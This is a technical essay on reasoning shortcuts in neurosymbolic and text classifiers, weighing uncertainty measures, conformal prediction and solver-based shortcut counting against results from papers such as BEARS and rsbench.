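Language models fine-tuned to classify text have no concept layer, but they can also be well calibrated while relying on shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, examined five such models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight tasks. For each prediction, they identified the three words or punctuation marks that influenced it most. If any of these was among the 5 percent most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset, they counted the prediction as relying on a shortcut.

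On AG News, a news topic classification task, all five models had a label ECE of 0.01, but between 92 and 97 percent of their predictions relied on shortcut cues. One model classified a story about US-Venezuela relations as business instead of world news, apparently because of the word "oil".

Bihani and Rayz's results support the claim that a low expected calibration error (ECE) does not rule out reliance on shortcuts. This is weaker than their own conclusion, that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. On hate speech, 92 to 95 percent of predictions relied on cues, but calibration was poor, with an ECE between 0.36 and 0.48.

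Even that contrast is uncertain, because the ECE values for tasks with two labels look too high. Judging by the reported scores, the models were right on more than 90 percent of movie reviews, yet their ECE was about 0.45. For both to be true, the models would have had to be barely more than 50 percent confident in most of their correct answers. More likely, the calculation used the probability of one fixed label instead of the probability of the predicted label.

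The definition of a shortcut is also broad enough to include the word "awesome" in a positive review, although the word is good evidence of a positive opinion.

Surface cues and reasoning shortcuts have different causes. A model learns to rely on "oil" because the word is associated with business stories in the training data, and stories that break this pattern could correct it. A reasoning shortcut can arise without such a pattern, and more data may not remove it, as in the example of pedestrians and red lights. The parallel therefore supports only the claim that a model's label predictions can be well calibrated even when it has a poor basis for them. It is not evidence that concept predictions are overconfident, because these language models do not predict concepts.

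## When the uncertainty signals are reliable

Each uncertainty measure discussed so far misses some wrong concepts caused by shortcuts, and each can also react to other things, such as a blurred image. The table compares the four main measures. All four start from a trained model, so the second column lists only what else each one needs.

| Signal | Needs | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
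| Concept entropy of one model | nothing more | any shortcut the model follows confidently | hard images, concepts that the rules leave unconstrained |
| Ensemble disagreement | labels and rules, to train more models | shortcuts that all members share | hard images, members that training pushes too far apart |
| Concept ECE | annotated concepts for testing | wrong concepts with suitably low confidence, errors on rare values | overconfidence on hard images |
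| Conformal set size | annotated concepts for calibration | confident errors rarer than the allowance | hard images, faulty annotations, small calibration sets |

Marconato and colleagues describe shortcuts in their survey as difficult to detect without concept supervision, and the second column shows why. Only entropy and ensemble disagreement can be used without annotated concepts. A single model that treats concepts as independent usually has to be confident about them to predict the labels well, so its low entropy is weak evidence that it has avoided a shortcut, which leaves ensemble disagreement as the remaining option.

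### Ensembles whose members share a shortcut

An ensemble reveals a shortcut only if its members learn different concepts. Suppose three shortcuts are equally likely and five networks each learn one independently. Each of the other four networks matches the first with probability 1/3, so all five agree with probability (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. If training worked like this, a plain deep ensemble would rarely miss a shortcut.

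Trained networks are much less varied than random choice would make them. This is clearest on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss models get almost no digits right, so their concept ECE is nearly equal to their average confidence. The rules allow six readings of each digit. If five networks each picked one at random, the most popular reading would get 43 percent of the votes on average. The plain deep ensembles in the BEARS paper had a concept ECE of 0.69 with DeepProbLog and 0.77 with the Semantic Loss, so their members must have agreed far more often.

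The results for unseen digit pairs on MNIST-Half support the same conclusion. The task's two shortcuts give different sums for every unseen pair except 1 + 1, so an ensemble that contained both would have low confidence on those pairs. With Logic Tensor Networks, Marconato and colleagues measured a label ECE of 0.94 for deep ensembles, the same as for a single network. With DeepProbLog, the ensembles' label ECE was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a single network, but the standard deviation over five repetitions rose from 0.01 to 0.13. Members probably agreed in some of these ensembles and differed in others.

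Even if training only moderately favors one shortcut, every member of an ensemble may learn it. If 80 percent of training runs end in the same shortcut, all members of a five-network ensemble learn it about a third of the time. Adding members helps slowly. Twenty networks still have a 36 percent chance of missing a solution that training reaches in one run out of twenty, and that solution may be the correct one. Members can also disagree on one concept while sharing an error on another. They might differ about traffic signs but all classify pedestrians as red lights.

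Agreement is better evidence in an ensemble trained with BEARS, because training rewards its members for differing. If they still agree on a concept, the labels may well determine it, provided the reward was strong enough. Too strong a reward makes members disagree even about concepts that the labels determine. In Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf's experiment, label accuracy also collapsed when this happened, so developers can check for the problem without concept annotations. Disagreement is evidence of ambiguity only if each member still predicts the labels accurately.

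### A possible false alarm on the digit 1

The BEARS paper reports high entropy on MNIST-Half for every digit except 0 and counts this as correct. But its appendix acknowledges that the training sums also determine the digit 1, so high entropy for 1 looks like a false alarm.

Another possible explanation is the way the paper measures entropy. The figure for 1 is the entropy of the prediction of whether an image shows a 1, averaged over all images, including those of other digits. One of the two shortcuts reads every 3 as a 1, so an ensemble with this shortcut gives images of a 3 some probability of being a 1. This raises the entropy for 1 even if the ensemble recognises every actual 1 with certainty.

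A model that gave the three possible readings equal weight would have the following entropies, assuming the digits occur as often as in the training pairs:

| Value | Average entropy in bits | Images that contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.13 | 3s |
| 2 | 0.52 | 2s, 3s and 4s |
| 3 | 0.52 | 2s, 3s and 4s |
| 4 | 0.39 | 2s and 4s |

Even a perfectly shortcut-aware model would have some entropy for the value 1. In an ensemble split evenly between the two shortcuts, the entropy for 1 would be half as high as for 2 or 4. The ensemble's digit accuracy of 43 percent equals the share of 0s and 1s in the data, which suggests that its top guess for a 1 is still a 1. The reported entropy is therefore weak evidence of a false alarm. Averaging the entropy over images of each true digit would show whether it is one, but this requires annotations.

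### Rare values under an average guarantee

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, which can hide a complete failure on a rare value. Suppose cyclists appear in 3 percent of dashcam frames and a model never recognises them. A developer calibrates the concept "cyclist present" on 1,000 annotated frames with an error allowance of 5 percent. The model is confidently wrong on 30 frames and right on the other 970. The threshold is the 951st lowest score, which is close to zero, so the prediction set for each new frame contains a single value.

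Coverage is then 97 percent, above the target, and the prediction sets are as small as possible, but coverage on frames with a cyclist is zero. The concept ECE would be about 0.03, and the model's entropy would be low. Of the four signals, only ensemble disagreement could reveal the problem, and only if some members had learned to recognise cyclists.

A smaller allowance would expose it. If the developer uses a Bonferroni correction, splitting a total allowance of 10 percent across the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, each concept gets less than 0.5 percent. The 30 errors then exceed the allowance, and nearly every set for this concept contains both "yes" and "no". The correction makes sets larger, but it also makes them sensitive to rarer errors.

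The developer could also calibrate each value separately, using only frames with a cyclist to set the threshold for "yes". Because the model gives the true value almost no probability on these frames, the threshold would be very high, and "yes" would stay in nearly every set. The high threshold would show the developer which value the model fails to recognise. But an allowance of 5 percent requires at least 19 annotated frames with a cyclist, and the developer would have to search about 630 randomly chosen frames to find that many.

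### Changes between calibration and use

The guarantee also assumes that calibration examples and later inputs come from the same source. If the car with the faulty cyclist concept moves to a city where 30 percent of frames contain a cyclist, coverage falls from 97 to 70 percent. The threshold depends only on the old calibration frames, so the sets still contain a single value and a user would see no change.

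A shift in how concepts combine can reduce label accuracy more than concept accuracy. In the BEARS experiments on MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog's label accuracy fell from 98 percent on familiar digit pairs to 6 percent on unseen ones, while its digit accuracy fell only from 43 to 39 percent. The network probably classified each digit as before. It classifies 0s and 1s correctly, and their share of the digits is 6 in 14 among the familiar pairs and 14 in 36 among the unseen ones, which matches the two digit accuracies.

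COCOCO's revision step would pass this failure on to the concepts. DeepProbLog's concept sets on MNIST-Half contain all 25 digit pairs before revision, so they would still contain the true pair after the shift. Most label sets would contain only one sum, which would be confidently predicted but wrong. Revision keeps only the digit pairs that match the label set, so it would discard the true pair about 94 percent of the time. Bortolotti and colleagues calibrated and evaluated on parts of the same test set, so their coverage results do not include such a shift. They cite methods for handling shifts, but COCOCO does not use them.

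Ensemble disagreement doesn't depend on a calibration set, so it is a useful complement to conformal sets when conditions may change.

### How many annotations the sets need

An error allowance of β requires at least 1/β − 1 calibration examples, so a 5 percent allowance requires at least 19. Splitting a 10 percent allowance equally among BDD-OIA's 21 concepts requires at least 209 examples per concept, or 4,389 yes-or-no annotations in total.

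These minimums give unstable results because the threshold is the highest score. Suppose a model confidently misreads 3 percent of images. A calibration set of 19 images has a 44 percent chance of including at least one misread image, in which case the concept sets contain nearly every value; otherwise they contain one. The same model can look useless or excellent depending on which images the developer annotated.

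The e-value version of COCOCO avoids the Bonferroni correction, but it doesn't necessarily need fewer annotations. With n calibration examples, a single concept's e-value cannot exceed n + 1, so one implausible concept among 21 raises the average to at most about (n + 1)/21. The average can reach 10, the threshold for an allowance of 10 percent, only if n is again at least about 209.

### Why not just measure accuracy?

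If a developer has annotated concepts, counting how many the model gets wrong is the better test of whether it has learned bad concepts. A DeepProbLog model on MNIST-Half misclassifies 57 percent of digits, so it would get about 11 of 19 annotated digits wrong. Cross-tabulating true and predicted values would also show which errors the model makes, for example that it classifies 2s as 3s, which the size of a set does not reveal.

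Such a table also gives some indication of the cause. If the model reads nearly every 2 as a 3 and every 3 as a 2, and the training labels allow this, a shortcut is the likely explanation. Scattered errors suggest images that are hard to read, though either cause can produce large sets.

Counting errors is also imprecise when few predictions are annotated. If all 19 annotated predictions are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 5 percent at the same confidence takes 59 annotated predictions, all correct.

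Set size can also distinguish between equally accurate models by how much probability they give the true value when their top guess is wrong, as the CIFAR-10 results showed.

Some of the annotations may be more valuable in training, where they can rule out shortcuts, but a developer cannot then use the same images for calibration.

### Counting shortcuts before training

Developers can also check a task before they train any model, by searching for wrong concept mappings that satisfy the rules on the training data. The tool rs-count does this, and is part of rsbench, a 2024 benchmark suite from largely the same researchers as BEARS. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes rs-count as listing all possible combinations of concepts and passing the problem to a solver for logical formulas. This works for MNIST-Half,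 but the 18 three-valued concepts of the Kandinsky task have about 387 million combinations.

Takemura and colleagues instead treat each kind of symbol, such as a handwritten 2, as an unknown. Every training example adds a constraint. For MNIST-Half, the constraints are the four sums, with the digits replaced by unknowns. The solver clingo then searches for solutions other than the intended one, stopping at 10,000. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts of this kind.

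| Task | Symbols | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Annotated symbols that remove them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR MNIST | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |

The 35 shortcuts for MNIST-EvenOdd match the hand count, not the published figure of 49.

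By default, the paper's algorithm searches only one-to-one mappings. On MNIST-Half, it finds no shortcuts, because both of the task's shortcuts merge two digits into one. Nothing in ordinary training prevents a network from merging digits, so the search should not be limited to one-to-one mappings.

Testing whether two values can be swapped is also not enough. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three symbols whose intended values are 0, 1 and 2. The rules require each symbol to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but shifting all three to 1, 2 and 0 satisfies every rule.

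Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of one-to-one shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to verify once found, but no known method can efficiently rule out shortcuts in every case. Counting them is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. These are worst-case results, and the solver needed about half a second or less on the eight benchmark tasks. A developer who wants only a warning can stop searching at the first shortcut.

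The last column of the table comes from a repair procedure that finds a shortcut, fixes the correct value of one symbol that the shortcut misreads, and repeats. For BDD-OIA it had to fix all 21 symbols, which amounts to annotating every concept. The paper also reports that the procedure failed within 100 steps on two other tasks, with 8 and 21 symbols, and links one failure to how hard it is to find the smallest repair. But each step fixes a symbol that was still free, so the procedure should finish after at most 8 or 21 steps, and the failures more likely come from the software.

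### What the counts leave out

Counting reasoning shortcuts requires knowing which concepts occur together in the training data. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the labels 6, 10 and 12 do not reveal which digits produced them. For BDD-OIA (driving scenes) and Kandinsky (coloured shapes), Takemura and colleagues used between two and eight synthetic examples. Fewer examples rule out fewer mappings, so these counts are upper bounds. A count of zero would be conclusive, but the high counts for these two tasks may partly reflect the small number of examples.

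Developers can get a lower bound by assuming that every combination of concepts occurs in training. Even under this assumption, a model can still swap pedestrians and red lights.

The method also assumes that the model maps a given symbol to the same concept every time, so it misses shortcuts that depend on the other symbols in the input. The survey describes one for addition, in which a network swaps the concepts for the left and right digits. The sum stays correct, but the swap is possible only if the network receives both images. The method also leaves out misreadings of individual images, such as those Xu found in multiplications by zero.

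### When counts and measurements agree

A count shows which wrong concepts training could produce, while the other signals describe a trained model. Both kinds of signal are reassuring on MNIST-Add, where the concept sets contain a single pair, and both indicate that the concepts may be wrong on MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd, where DeepProbLog's sets contain every possible pair.

The solver's list of solutions can also help explain an ensemble's uncertainty. In MNIST-Half, the three solutions assign the values 2, 3 and 4 to an image of a 2. If the ensemble divides its probability among these values, ambiguous labels are a likely cause. If it also gives substantial probability to 0, the image may be hard to read or some members may have trained badly. This comparison needs no concept annotations beyond knowing which digit pairs occur in training.

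The two checks can disagree because a model doesn't always learn a shortcut that is possible. On XOR MNIST, nine of van Krieken and colleagues' 20 independent models learned the correct digits. Testing those nine on annotated examples would show no shortcut, even though the count shows that one is possible.

Concepts can also be wrong when the count of reasoning shortcuts is zero. This happened in the MNIST-EvenOdd variant with annotations for 4 and 9, where DeepProbLog still misread almost every digit. Only a test on annotated digits would reveal this training failure.
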